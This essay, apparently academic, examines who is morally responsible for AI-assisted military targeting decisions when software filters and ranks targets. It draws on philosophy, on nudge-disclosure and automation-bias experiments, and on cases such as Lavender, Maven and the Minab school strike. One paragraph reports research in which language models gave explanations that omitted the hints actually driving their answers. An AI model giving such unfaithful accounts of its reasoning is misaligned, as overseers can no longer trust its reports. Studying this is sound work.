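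Todd and Tognazzini consider three ways to repair Fischer and Ravizza's theory. The first is to say that anyone who can recognise one reason can recognise them all, but people plainly have blind spots. The second is to limit this claim to reasons of the same type, so that anyone who recognises one person's pain as a reason can recognise everyone's. But Tony might be blind to the whole type, and pain might be the only reason against the slap. The third, which Todd and Tognazzini prefer, is to require that the person be receptive to the actual reason. There must be a possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, the same sufficient reason is present, and the person recognises it.

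Whether the commander meets this requirement depends on what we hold fixed between the two situations. If we hold only her deliberation fixed, we can imagine that the map shows the school, in which case she recognises the reason and meets the requirement. If we also hold the map fixed, there may be no situation in which she learns about the school from her screen, and she fails to meet it.

The commander also differs from Tony, who knows that the slap will hurt you but cannot see why that matters. She understands why schools matter but doesn't know that there is one. Fischer and Ravizza treat knowledge and control as separate conditions of responsibility, so they could say that she controlled her approval but has an excuse for it.

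### The commander alone, or the commander with her software

There is a good case for counting only the commander's own deliberation as the mechanism. If a lookout misses a boat because his binoculars are cracked, we say he couldn't see it, not that he reasons badly. And if everything that supplies the commander with information were part of her deliberation, her scouts and yesterday's newspaper would be part of it too.

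The case for including the software is that, besides supplying information, it now does part of the work of choosing which facts about a target deserve the commander's attention. This work takes judgment when human staff do it. The software does its part every night and makes the same omission each time.

A simple calculation shows how much the omission can matter. Let s be the share of nearby schools that the screen shows, and r the share of those cases in which the commander rejects the target because of the school. If she can learn about schools only from the screen, the chance that a nearby school stops a strike is

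s × r

If the map shows half of the schools, and the commander rejects nine targets in ten when the map shows a school there, the chance that she rejects a target because of a school is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Training her never to overlook a school on the map would raise the chance only to 0.5. Improving the map instead, so that it shows nine schools in ten, would raise it to 0.81. If the map shows no schools, the chance is zero, however conscientious she is.

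Whether the strikes respond to the presence of schools therefore depends on the commander and the software together. But the combined mechanism may not be hers in Fischer and Ravizza's sense. If she does not know that the map omits schools, she has taken responsibility for her own deliberation, but it is doubtful that she has taken responsibility for a selection process she knows nothing about. Even taking responsibility for it might not be enough. *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (2018), where "akrasia" means weakness of will, offers a counterexample to the claim that a person who meets Fischer and Ravizza's conditions actually guides her action.

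The commander would have a better claim to own the combined process if someone had told her what the map leaves out and she had chosen to use it with that in mind. She might then send a scout to look for schools before approving any strike in a town, which would make her decisions responsive to schools again even though the map had not improved.

### When she should have known

People often excuse those who act in ignorance, but not when the ignorance is their own fault. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Holly Smith describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He didn't know this could happen, but he would have known if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. His earlier failure to read it makes his ignorance culpable.

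Gideon Rosen took a more lenient view in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004). He argued that we can blame people for acting in ignorance only if they earlier did something they knew was wrong. If the doctor sincerely saw nothing wrong with skipping the journal, we have to look further back, and we may never find an act the doctor knew was wrong.

Rosen's view would excuse many officers who never thought to ask what their targeting software leaves out. The view is hard to accept in their case, because a commander has taken on a duty to inquire, and the First Additional Protocol requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are not civilian. A commander who breaches that duty without noticing has still failed to do what she undertook.

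How much she is to blame for not knowing about the depot therefore depends on what she could reasonably have done to find out. If she narrowed the filter herself last week because long lists annoyed her, she is at fault in much the same way as the doctor. If she has an hour and knows that she can open the 388 discarded detections with one click, she is careless to accept two expected deaths without looking for a better target. If she has only ten minutes for twelve nominations, her failure to look is easier to forgive. If nobody told her that a filter existed, the fault lies mainly with whoever installed it.

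Suppose the commander never tries to open the discarded detections, and the army had locked them anyway. In an example of Peter van Inwagen's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, Bob sees someone attacking a man outside his house and decides that calling the police isn't worth the trouble. He doesn't know that every phone in the city is out of order. Bob seems not to be responsible for failing to call the police, because he couldn't have, but he may be responsible for failing to try. Similarly, the commander isn't to blame for failing to find the depot, but she is to blame for not looking.

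In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. US Central Command's investigation, published the following year, found that the crew had taken off without the list of sites they were not allowed to attack, and that an equipment failure in flight had cut off their electronic messages. About a minute before firing, they gave their headquarters the coordinates of the building. The headquarters had the list, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched the hospital's. The officers who had the list and failed to check it had less excuse for their ignorance than the crew did, though the crew could have asked for the check before they fired.

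### An adequate range of options

Joseph Raz, whose account of authority supports some kinds of deference, thought that autonomy requires alternatives. In *The Morality of Freedom* he describes an autonomous person as part author of his own life, and says such a person needs suitable mental abilities, independence from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options.

Raz illustrates the need for options with two invented characters. The Man in the Pit has fallen into a pit and will spend the rest of his life there. He has enough food and feels no pain, but he can choose only things like whether to eat now or a little later and whether to scratch his ear. The Hounded Woman shares a small desert island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. She needs all her strength and ingenuity to stay alive, and never has a chance to think about anything else.

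Both have many decisions to make, but all of his are trivial and all of hers serve only her survival. Raz concludes that an adequate range of options must include both important and minor choices, and that the options must differ from one another. Someone choosing among hundreds of identical houses on identical sites has hardly any choice compared with someone choosing between a flat in town and a house in the suburbs.

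By this standard, the list of twelve nominations is poor. Apart from refusing all twelve, each of the commander's 4,096 possible answers is a set of air strikes on targets that passed the filter. None includes warning the residents, blocking the road out of town or waiting until the street is empty. A list of those three options and a strike on the truck would be a third as long but offer much more choice. The commander's situation partly resembles that of each of Raz's characters. She can adjust small things, such as the order in which she reads the nominations, but the rocket fire leaves her no time to think about anything except what to bomb next.

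In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall thinks it is better to ask which range of options would be best for a person than which would be adequate. He also argues, against Raz, that some people may need access to immoral options. Even if people need such options to live well, that is no reason to put unlawful targets on a commander's list, since the army doesn't give her the list to serve her autonomy. The longest list isn't the best one either, since nobody could judge 400 detections in ten minutes.

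### One decision and a whole life

Raz's condition applies to a whole life and doesn't transfer easily to one decision. A surgeon may have only one operation that could save a patient who is bleeding to death, but she still decides to perform it. When Eisenhower ordered the invasion of Normandy, his realistic alternative was to wait about two weeks for the next suitable tides. He had little variety to choose from, yet the decision was clearly his. So the sameness of the twelve strikes does not prove that the commander only ratifies them.

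The condition applies better to her career. If an officer spends three years approving and rejecting nominations and never sets an aim or proposes a course of action, she has lost most of what makes command a job in which people use their own judgment. That could be a serious complaint for her to make, but the families in the warehouse have no stake in whether she leads an autonomous life.

They do have a stake in whether she could compare the strike with something less dangerous. So a better standard for a single decision is whether the list includes the serious alternatives that might change her mind, or whether she has the means and time to ask for them. The number of options alone doesn't determine whether a decision meets this standard.

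Those who think the commander remains the author of the decision will say that she always has an alternative, because she can refuse. Raz gives a reason to doubt that being able to refuse is always worth much. He imagines a man who can turn down a career as an electrician only by murdering someone. If the man becomes an electrician to avoid committing murder, Raz says, his choice is forced, even though he was free to refuse.

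The commander's refusal may also have terrible consequences. Suppose the rockets will probably kill five residents if she does nothing. Striking the truck will probably kill two civilians, while striking the depot would stop the rockets just as well and kill no one. If the depot isn't on her list, she compares five deaths with two and rightly approves the strike on the truck. Two people then die unnecessarily, even though she was free to refuse. Being able to refuse protects civilians from strikes that are worse than doing nothing, but not from a strike like this one, which is worse than an option nobody showed her.

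### What each tradition gets right

Raz thought that people without an adequate range of options are still responsible for their actions. He says that the reluctant electrician is fully responsible for what he does, although he is not autonomous. Frankfurt could agree, because he was asking what makes someone responsible for an action, not what makes a life autonomous. In their survey of objections to nudging, Schmidt and Engelen similarly distinguish freedom of choice, which depends on a person's external options, from volitional autonomy, which depends on whether her actions reflect ends that are truly her own.

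Having alternatives and exercising judgment are separate, and a commander can do either without the other. In the case of the tampered software, the commander could not have chosen a different target, but she made up her own mind about all three. Another commander might have an hour, a varied list and every discarded detection at hand, yet exercise hardly any judgment because she approves the first nomination out of habit.

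Fischer traces part of the disagreement to what people value about being responsible. Those who insist on alternatives, he says, value making a difference to the world, whereas he values a kind of self-expression, like writing a sentence in the story of one's life. Self-expression doesn't require that the story could have gone differently. But self-expression seems a strange thing to value most in a commander. If her careful reasoning could never have changed which building the bomb hit, the people inside would have little reason to care how well the decision expressed her judgment.

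For the usual kind of filter, the two traditions are compatible if we ask what she chose the truck over. Suppose she sees the truck but not the depot, and carefully weighs two expected deaths against the rockets. She is the author of the decision to strike the truck rather than leave it alone, but not of a decision to strike it rather than the depot, because she never made that comparison, and perhaps nobody did. She could give an investigator a good reason for approving the strike, but he would have to ask whoever set the filter why two people died when nobody needed to.

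## Whether disclosing the ranking logic restores authorship

Before the commander decides, an army could tell her how its software filters and ranks targets, instead of leaving an investigator to find out afterwards. If her decision is less her own because she doesn't know what went into the list, telling her seems the obvious remedy. How well it works depends on what the army tells her and whether she can use it.

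### Four things to disclose

| What the army discloses | Example | Obstacle it could remove |
|---|---|---|
| That a ranking exists | Software put these twelve targets in order | She mistakes the order for chance or a colleague's advice |
| What the ranking optimises | Each expected civilian casualty lowers a target's score by 0.5 | She cannot accept or reject a value judgment she doesn't know about |
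| Why this target ranks where it does | The truck has a military value of 8 and two expected casualties | She cannot check the facts behind the rank |
| What the filter left out | A fuel depot outside the town | She cannot compare the strike with a safer one |

If the commander knows only that software ranked the list, she might start from the bottom, but she can't tell whether she should ignore the ranking. Learning the weight is more useful because it gives her some insight into what counts as valuable in the ranking, which Zeiser's recruiter Susan lacked.

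She still has to work out whether the weight makes a difference. Suppose target A has a higher military value than target B but endangers more civilians. A then ranks above B as long as the weight is below

w* = (V_A − V_B) / (H_A − H_B)

For the truck and the radar post, this is (8 − 6) / (2 − 0) = 1. The screen could note that the truck ranks higher only if each expected civilian casualty lowers a target's score by less than one point. She could then decide whether her own weight is above or below 1 without choosing an exact figure, but she would also need to know what a point means. At a weight of 1, destroying the radar post, with its value of 6, would be worth up to six expected civilian casualties. Seeing that, she might well want a higher weight.

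Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, want software for Brazil's armed forces to justify each recommendation so that users can trace it to its data sources. They would test a prototype partly by measuring the share of recommendations with a complete chain of evidence. With such a chain, the commander could check the label "hostile" against the drone image behind it. But complete chains for all twelve nominations would not lead her to the fuel depot, because it was not among them.

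### Disclosing what the filter removed

The commander cannot read 388 discarded detections in ten minutes, but the software could group them by why it discarded them. Suppose 240 were duplicates, 90 lay outside her area, 40 had low confidence scores and 18 were probably real targets with too low a priority. At ten seconds each, she could look through the 18 in three minutes and might find the depot among them.

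Grouping the detections would get the commander only partly out of the triage trap. Someone still decides how to group them, and if the software had mistaken the depot for a duplicate, she would probably not notice. The groups also leave out anything the drone never filmed and any option nobody worked out, such as blocking the road.

The army may not know what its software leaves out. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes the problem of "audit asymmetry". If an army can see a commercial model's behaviour only through the supplier's documents and a closed interface, its operators may be unable to reconstruct why the model suppressed something. Wei and Shu propose that the state keep its own rules and logs outside the supplier's model. The army could then tell the commander what those rules removed, though perhaps not what the model never put forward.

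### Nudges that people know about

If the ranking logic were disclosed, philosophers who think manipulation has to be hidden would not count the ranking as manipulation. Whether disclosure would also free the commander from the ranking's influence is an empirical question, and most of the relevant experiments are about default options.

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, recruited 758 Carnegie Mellon alumni and *New York Times* readers to complete hypothetical instructions for their end-of-life care. The form asked about five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes. On some forms the answers favouring comfort were already ticked, and on others the answers favouring prolonging life were. The researchers told some participants about the defaults beforehand and the rest only afterwards. Everyone then completed a second form with nothing ticked. The table shows how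 often participants chose comfort, averaged over the five treatments.

| | Comfort ticked | Prolonging life ticked | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not warned | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 |
| Warned beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 |
| Told afterwards, second form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 |

The effect was a little over half as large among people who had a warning as among those who had none. For single treatments, it was statistically significant only for dialysis. The defaults had no effect on answers to a broader question about the goal of care, where more than 75 per cent of every group preferred comfort. People with firm views seem to resist a default with or without a warning.

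*Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?* (Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues, 2018) tested disclosed defaults with real money. In the working paper's account of the experiment, 214 students in Rotterdam each received €10 and could give some of it to a climate fund. Students without a default gave €1.67 on average, and those with a default of €8 gave €3.24. Students who also read that the default might influence them gave €2.49, those who instead read its purpose gave €2.92, and those who read both gave €2.85.

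The differences among the four groups with a default were not statistically significant, but each group had only about forty students, so the experiment could easily have missed a large effect. On the paper's figures, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of mentioning the influence runs from gifts about 50 cents larger to gifts €2 smaller. A €2 drop would more than cancel the €1.57 that the default had added.

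A larger body of evidence also suggests that disclosure rarely weakens a default much. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 effects from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Announced nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. This advantage disappeared in studies that included a group without any nudge, and estimates corrected for publication bias ranged from slightly below zero to 0.40, depending on the method. Of the 117 effects, 103 involved defaults and only two came from field experiments.

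Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reaches a similar conclusion but doubts that participants always took in the disclosure. In several studies, about half or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about it. In two experiments, about a third of participants noticed that a form had an option already selected, and the share rose only to almost 60 per cent when a message pointed it out. Some messages also asked for help, which gave people another reason to comply. One told participants that following the default would guarantee that the researchers met their objectives.

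### Endorsement or helplessness

People who keep following a default they know about may endorse it. *To follow or not to follow the herd?* (Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz, 2021) argues that people who follow a nudge knowing how it works signal that they do not object to the choice. Alternatively, they may be unable to correct for the influence because they can't tell what they would have chosen without it.

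The experiment on end-of-life care gives some support to the second explanation. Participants knew that other people had received the opposite default, so they had no reason to treat theirs as a recommendation. Because they received their forms at random, about the same share of those with a warning would have chosen comfort under either default if they had followed only their own preferences. The gap of 9.5 points suggests that the default changed roughly one answer in ten. Loewenstein and colleagues suspect that a default may lead people to think about the choice in a way that makes the default seem reasonable, in which case telling them afterwards comes too late.

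Some of these participants may have had no firm preference and been happy to leave the tick in place. They were entitled to do so because the care was their own, but the commander is deciding about other people's lives. Her failure to object to the order of the list doesn't show that she has weighed those lives.

### An announced ranking

The closest experiments to the commander's situation are about search results. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments in which 3,600 people in 39 countries had up to 15 minutes to research the two main candidates in Britain's 2015 election. Everyone could open the same 30 pages, but for some, the pages favouring one candidate came first.

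With no warning, the biased order increased votes for the favoured candidate by 39.0 per cent. A banner naming the candidate reduced the increase to 22.1 per cent, and adding a label to each result reduced it to 13.8 per cent. People who saw the warnings also spent more time on lower-ranked results. Only alternating between pages for each candidate eliminated the effect.

Detailed disclosure therefore removed almost two-thirds of the ranking's influence, which is encouraging for the commander. But the labels told people which side each page favored, so they knew how to compensate. A note that software ranked the targets by priority would tell her much less about how to do that. An army also can't copy the complete remedy, which was to alternate between two sides, because a list of twelve unlike targets doesn't have two sides.

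Among people who saw no warning, those who noticed the ranking's bias shifted further towards the favoured candidate than those who did not. A commander who works out for herself that the software ranks trucks higher might likewise take this as a sign that trucks matter.

A ranking may also not affect the choice, in which case there is no influence to disclose. In *Testing the impact of overt and covert ordering interventions on sustainable consumption choices*, a 2023 trial by Zhuo, Ratajczak and colleagues, 1,842 people shopped for a meal in a mock online supermarket. The Food Standards Agency reports that participants chose a more sustainable product 59.5 per cent of the time when the order was random, 58.8 per cent when the greenest products came first, and 59.6 per cent when shoppers also knew about the order.

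### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also change how advisers behave. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar, with suggestions from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high, and only some of these had to disclose that incentive. Those who disclosed it suggested about $24 on average, compared with about $20 from those who didn't. The estimators discounted the advice after disclosure, but not by enough, and did worse than those who weren't told about the conflict.

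Cain and his colleagues suggest that the advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and felt freer to do so once they had given a warning. Similarly, an analyst who knows that the screen reads "machine-generated label, verify before use" may check the truck's label less carefully because he thinks the commander has had fair warning. The commander may then trust the label only slightly less, although it has become much less reliable.

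### Explanations and reliance

Greipl, writing for the Lieber Institute, quotes a promise by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that new machine-learning systems will be able to "explain their rationale". An explanation might help the commander reject bad advice, or it might only make the advice more persuasive.

Early experiments found both effects. Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations could reduce overreliance when they made an answer easier to check. An outline around the visible part of the truck's load would help the commander check it herself, but the phrase "features consistent with a rocket launcher" would not.

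More recent work is also mixed. In a 2025 review of 35 studies of automation bias, Romeo and Conti concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. They warned that overly technical or overly simple explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced users. They thought it was more promising to get users to engage actively with the advice.

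In a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 308 people relied more on a language model's answers, both correct and incorrect, when the model explained them. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. This supports the Brazilian proposal's emphasis on traceable evidence, because a commander who can open the scout's report and the drone image is better placed to catch an error than one who reads a fluent paragraph about them.

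### Explanations that do not match the computation

An explanation can also be false. If the software really ranks targets by R = V − wH, it can report the exact calculation that put the truck third. The label "hostile" is harder to explain because a neural network produced it from thousands or millions of numerical values, and any short account omits most of that process.

One common kind of explanation colours the parts of an image that supposedly most affected the model's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a model's learned values with random ones and found that some methods of making these pictures still produced similar results. Such a picture might highlight the truck's load even if the model had learned nothing about loads.

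Language models can give misleading explanations of their answers. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed models examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39 per cent. Newer models may do better or worse, but the fluency of their explanations is not evidence of either.

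Suppose the software attributes the label to the long load, when the model was responding to the nearby warehouse. If the commander can see the load clearly, the explanation may still help her, because it directs her to evidence she can judge. But she'll be wrong about what would change the label. If the scout reports pipes and the score stays at 0.90, she may think the score already takes his report into account. Her decision would then rest partly on a judgment that no person or machine had made.

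### Disclosure in ten minutes

The commander can learn some of this before her shift, including what the ranking optimises and what kinds of detection the filter removes. During the ten minutes, reading disclosures leaves less time to look at targets. If she spent twenty seconds on an explanation of each nomination and three minutes on the 18 low-priority detections, she would have three minutes left to look at the targets, or 15 seconds each.

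A better design would explain only the strikes that endanger civilians and show her the removed detections most likely to be alternatives to those strikes. For the truck, one line might be enough: a depot outside the town, removed for low priority, with no expected casualties. But the software would have to identify the depot as a target whose destruction could also stop the rocket fire, and it could get that wrong too. Greipl thinks that requiring people to engage critically with a system's output may reduce the risks but is unlikely to be enough.

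An experiment with trained officers could show how much disclosure helps. Before seeing any list, each officer would choose between pairs of strikes, so that researchers could estimate the weight he gives to civilian casualties. Chance would then decide whether his list used a weight of 0.5 or 2, which of the four disclosures he received, if any, and whether he had ten minutes or an hour. The measure of the ranking's influence would be

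D = share striking the truck when w is 0.5 − share striking it when w is 2

Suppose D is 30 percentage points without disclosure. If telling officers the weight brings D close to zero, and their choices follow the weights they revealed beforehand, disclosure has restored their authorship of that part of the decision. If D stays at 25 among officers who can correctly state the weight, it still influences their choices even though they know about it. If D falls to 5 when officers have an hour but stays at 25 when they have ten minutes, they need more than ten minutes to use what they know.

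To test disclosure of what the filter removed, the researchers could count how many officers found the depot and chose it over the truck. They could also give some officers a false explanation of the truck's rank, along with evidence that contradicted it. If those officers approved the strike as often as officers given a true explanation, the explanations would be leading officers to approve the strike without helping them judge the target.

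## What experiments and wartime reports show about human review

In most experiments, a person identifies an object, learns how an AI or another person identified it, and can then change her answer. This task is simpler than the commander's. Reports from recent wars describe real targeting, but they rely heavily on anonymous sources and rarely describe what the people who approved a strike were thinking.

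### Advice given at random

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more.

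Colin Holbrook and colleagues simulated drone strikes in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw a rapid series of aerial images marked as showing enemies or civilians, then had to recall how a particular image had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with them, and they decided whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot's responses were random. When it disagreed, they usually changed their answers, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50.

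The participants could check the robot's opinion only against a fading memory, which probably helps explain why so many deferred to it. The commander is in a similar position if she has only a label and a few seconds with a blurred image.

### The West Point experiment

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

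Participants learned to recognise enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In each round they gave an answer and then usually received advice, which was right or wrong at random. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and a note described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

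The main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds. In the harder rounds, the researchers hid one of the three features completely, so participants could not check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to match wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Coded as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
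| Predicted rate of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the second and fourth rows differ mainly because the second row counts all the rounds, including those in which the AI was right. If the AI was wrong in half the rounds, cadets followed its advice in 20 of those 258 rounds, or 7.8 per cent, and the public in 143 of 796, or 18.0 per cent. These rates are close to the predictions in the fourth row, which also adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and experience of and trust in AI. The fourth row is therefore the better guide to how often people give in to a mistaken AI. Its 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 for the public, do not overlap.

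Cadets also changed their answers more often when the note said the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when it said testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to them. The public hardly responded to either factor.

These switching rates come from the paper's text, which gives overall rates of 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for the public. Its summary tables give 14 and 23 per cent, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Cadets changed their minds less often than the public in both sets of figures.

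### Why 44 per cent is not a measure of distrust

The researchers counted someone as following the AI's advice only if she changed her answer to match it. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, saw that the AI agreed and kept her answer would apparently count as rejecting correct advice, which the researchers called "algorithm aversion". They coded over 44 per cent of rounds as algorithm aversion, but that figure does not establish that both groups distrusted the AI.

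Kahn and colleagues say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals suggest that they counted the others too. Cadets received AI advice in 44 per cent of 2,360 rounds, and half of those rounds were easy. That gives about 519 easy rounds with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516.

A rough correction shows how much this could matter. Suppose the AI was right in 258 of the cadets' rounds, and the cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as in practice. They would already have agreed with the AI in about 199 of those rounds. That leaves 59 disagreements, and about 30 of the 229 coded rejections would be real. Cadets would then have rejected good advice about half the time when it contradicted them, which is still a high rate but a different finding from the one in the table. According to the paper, its measure cannot fully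 separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

### What might explain the cadets' results

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, which includes courses on AI, may have helped. The cadets did know more about AI, but in the regression neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice.

Skill at the task is another possible explanation, since someone who can recognise the aircraft has less use for advice. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent, when guessing would give 50 per cent. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds give only a crude measure of skill.

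The two surveys were also three years apart. Horowitz and Kahn ran theirs in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, and the cadets took part in May 2025. The researchers reply that the aircraft did not change and that the average person still knows little about AI. Their reply is convincing about the task, but less so about people's readiness to believe a computer. The comparison group came from nine countries, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part.

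The experiment may understate how often officers would follow a system they had come to trust. Its AI was wrong about half the time, whereas the commander's software in the earlier example labelled about 95 per cent of vehicles correctly. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. So a good record gives the commander grounds to defer, but it may also make her less likely to notice the one label in twenty that is wrong.

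Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they want similar tests of mid- and late-career officers. Paul Lushenko has surveyed American cadets and officers about which military uses of AI they would trust, but such surveys don't measure what they do when a system is wrong.

### Patriot and Vincennes

Two failures of air defence show why teaching people to trust machines less, or more, is not enough. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as a radar-seeking missile. The battery's crew received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly, thought it was coming for them and had about a minute to act. They fired and killed both airmen.

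On 2 April another Patriot battery killed an American pilot, Nathan White, after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers readied without realising that they would then fire automatically. If so, nobody approved that shot, and the Patriot was operating as an autonomous weapon instead of a decision-support system.

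The crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* made the opposite error in July 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The US Navy's investigation gives a less clear-cut account. Aegis recorded an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a military code. They seem to have misread the data under stress more than they knowingly rejected it.

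The crew that shot down the Tornado needed a reason to doubt the classification on their screen, while the *Vincennes* crew needed to look at their screen again. These mistakes also don't clearly show who authored the decision to fire. William Rogers, the captain of the *Vincennes*, had less than four minutes to weigh an apparent attack against the chance that the aircraft was harmless. He made his own decision, but based it on false information. The crew that shot down the Tornado had little to consider beyond the machine's classification.

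### Gospel and Lavender

The best-known accounts of AI targeting in Gaza appeared in *+972*. In November 2023 the magazine described Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets. In April 2024 it reported on Lavender, which marks people. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the reporter Yuval Abraham that Lavender rated Gaza's residents by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said that at its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

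Abraham's sources said that the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found that about 90 per cent were right and approved Lavender's general use. Officers then often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that he was a man. At that rate, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

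Checking that a target is male would catch a woman the software had wrongly marked, but not a man who shared a fighter's nickname or was using a fighter's old phone. The sources said Lavender made both of these errors about men.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target is lawful. Later reporting also cast doubt on the first accounts. Kahn and colleagues cite a December 2024 article by Elizabeth Dwoskin in *The Washington Post* and consider it likely that operators had more than a few seconds to decide. They read Israel's use of Lavender as reflecting the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

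Outsiders cannot settle this without the army's records, but the second account does not show that a person judged each target. A commander who knowingly accepts a 10 per cent error rate has made a grave judgment, but he has made it once for thousands of people. Peter Asaro, who wants a considered decision about each life, would object to that even if every officer followed the rules carefully. Kahn and colleagues point out that if staff are following army procedures when they trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers responsible and is not automation bias by the operator.

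### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

In the war with Iran, besides pairing targets with weapons, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield and generated courses of action, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Before the war, about twenty people in the 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven to match the work of a targeting cell that needed more than two thousand in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A cell that small has far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

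Public evidence of Maven's accuracy is thin. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven closer to 60, with much worse results in snow. Newer versions may well do better. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, argues that advocates have no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Those who claim an improvement should provide evidence of it. A rise in deaths does not show that Maven made targeting worse, however, because the number and type of strikes may also have changed.

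Accounts differ on what Anthropic's model Claude contributed. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven to identify points of interest. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, writes that Maven, running Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts could describe the same work, since a point of interest becomes a target nomination once somebody puts it forward. But analysts have more left to decide when they receive unranked places to examine than when they receive a ranked list of targets.

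### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers.

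The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base, and a separate entrance. An American analyst reportedly noticed such changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026). The database still listed the site as military.

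The Pentagon's targeting systems contained warnings that some Iranian records were out of date. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* recounts that three sources told CNN senior commanders approved some strikes anyway, and that two of the sources said the reason was "expediency". Aydogan's (2026) *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* reports that analysts had updated records on mobile and more threatening targets first and left many fixed sites largely unverified.

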